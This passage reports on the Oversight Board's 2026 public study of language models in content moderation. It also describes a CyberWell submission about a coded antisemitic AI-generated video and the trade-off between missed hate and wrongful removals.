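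The Oversight Board began a study of language models in moderation on October 1, 2026. The study covers testing and audits, and the Board also asked the public how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, which cases should go to people, how appeals should work, and what research exists on languages with little training data. Its co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, had already called for regular audits of real decisions and for people to use the results to retrain the models. The Board had not published its report by early December.

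One response, from CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that tracks antisemitism online, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. Its text reads "- 6 million" beside a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. A filter that reads only the caption could easily miss this, and one that flagged every juice box would flag many harmless posts. CyberWell worries mostly about hatred that stays up, while EFF puts more emphasis on speech that platforms wrongly remove, so the two groups would probably choose different thresholds for the same model.
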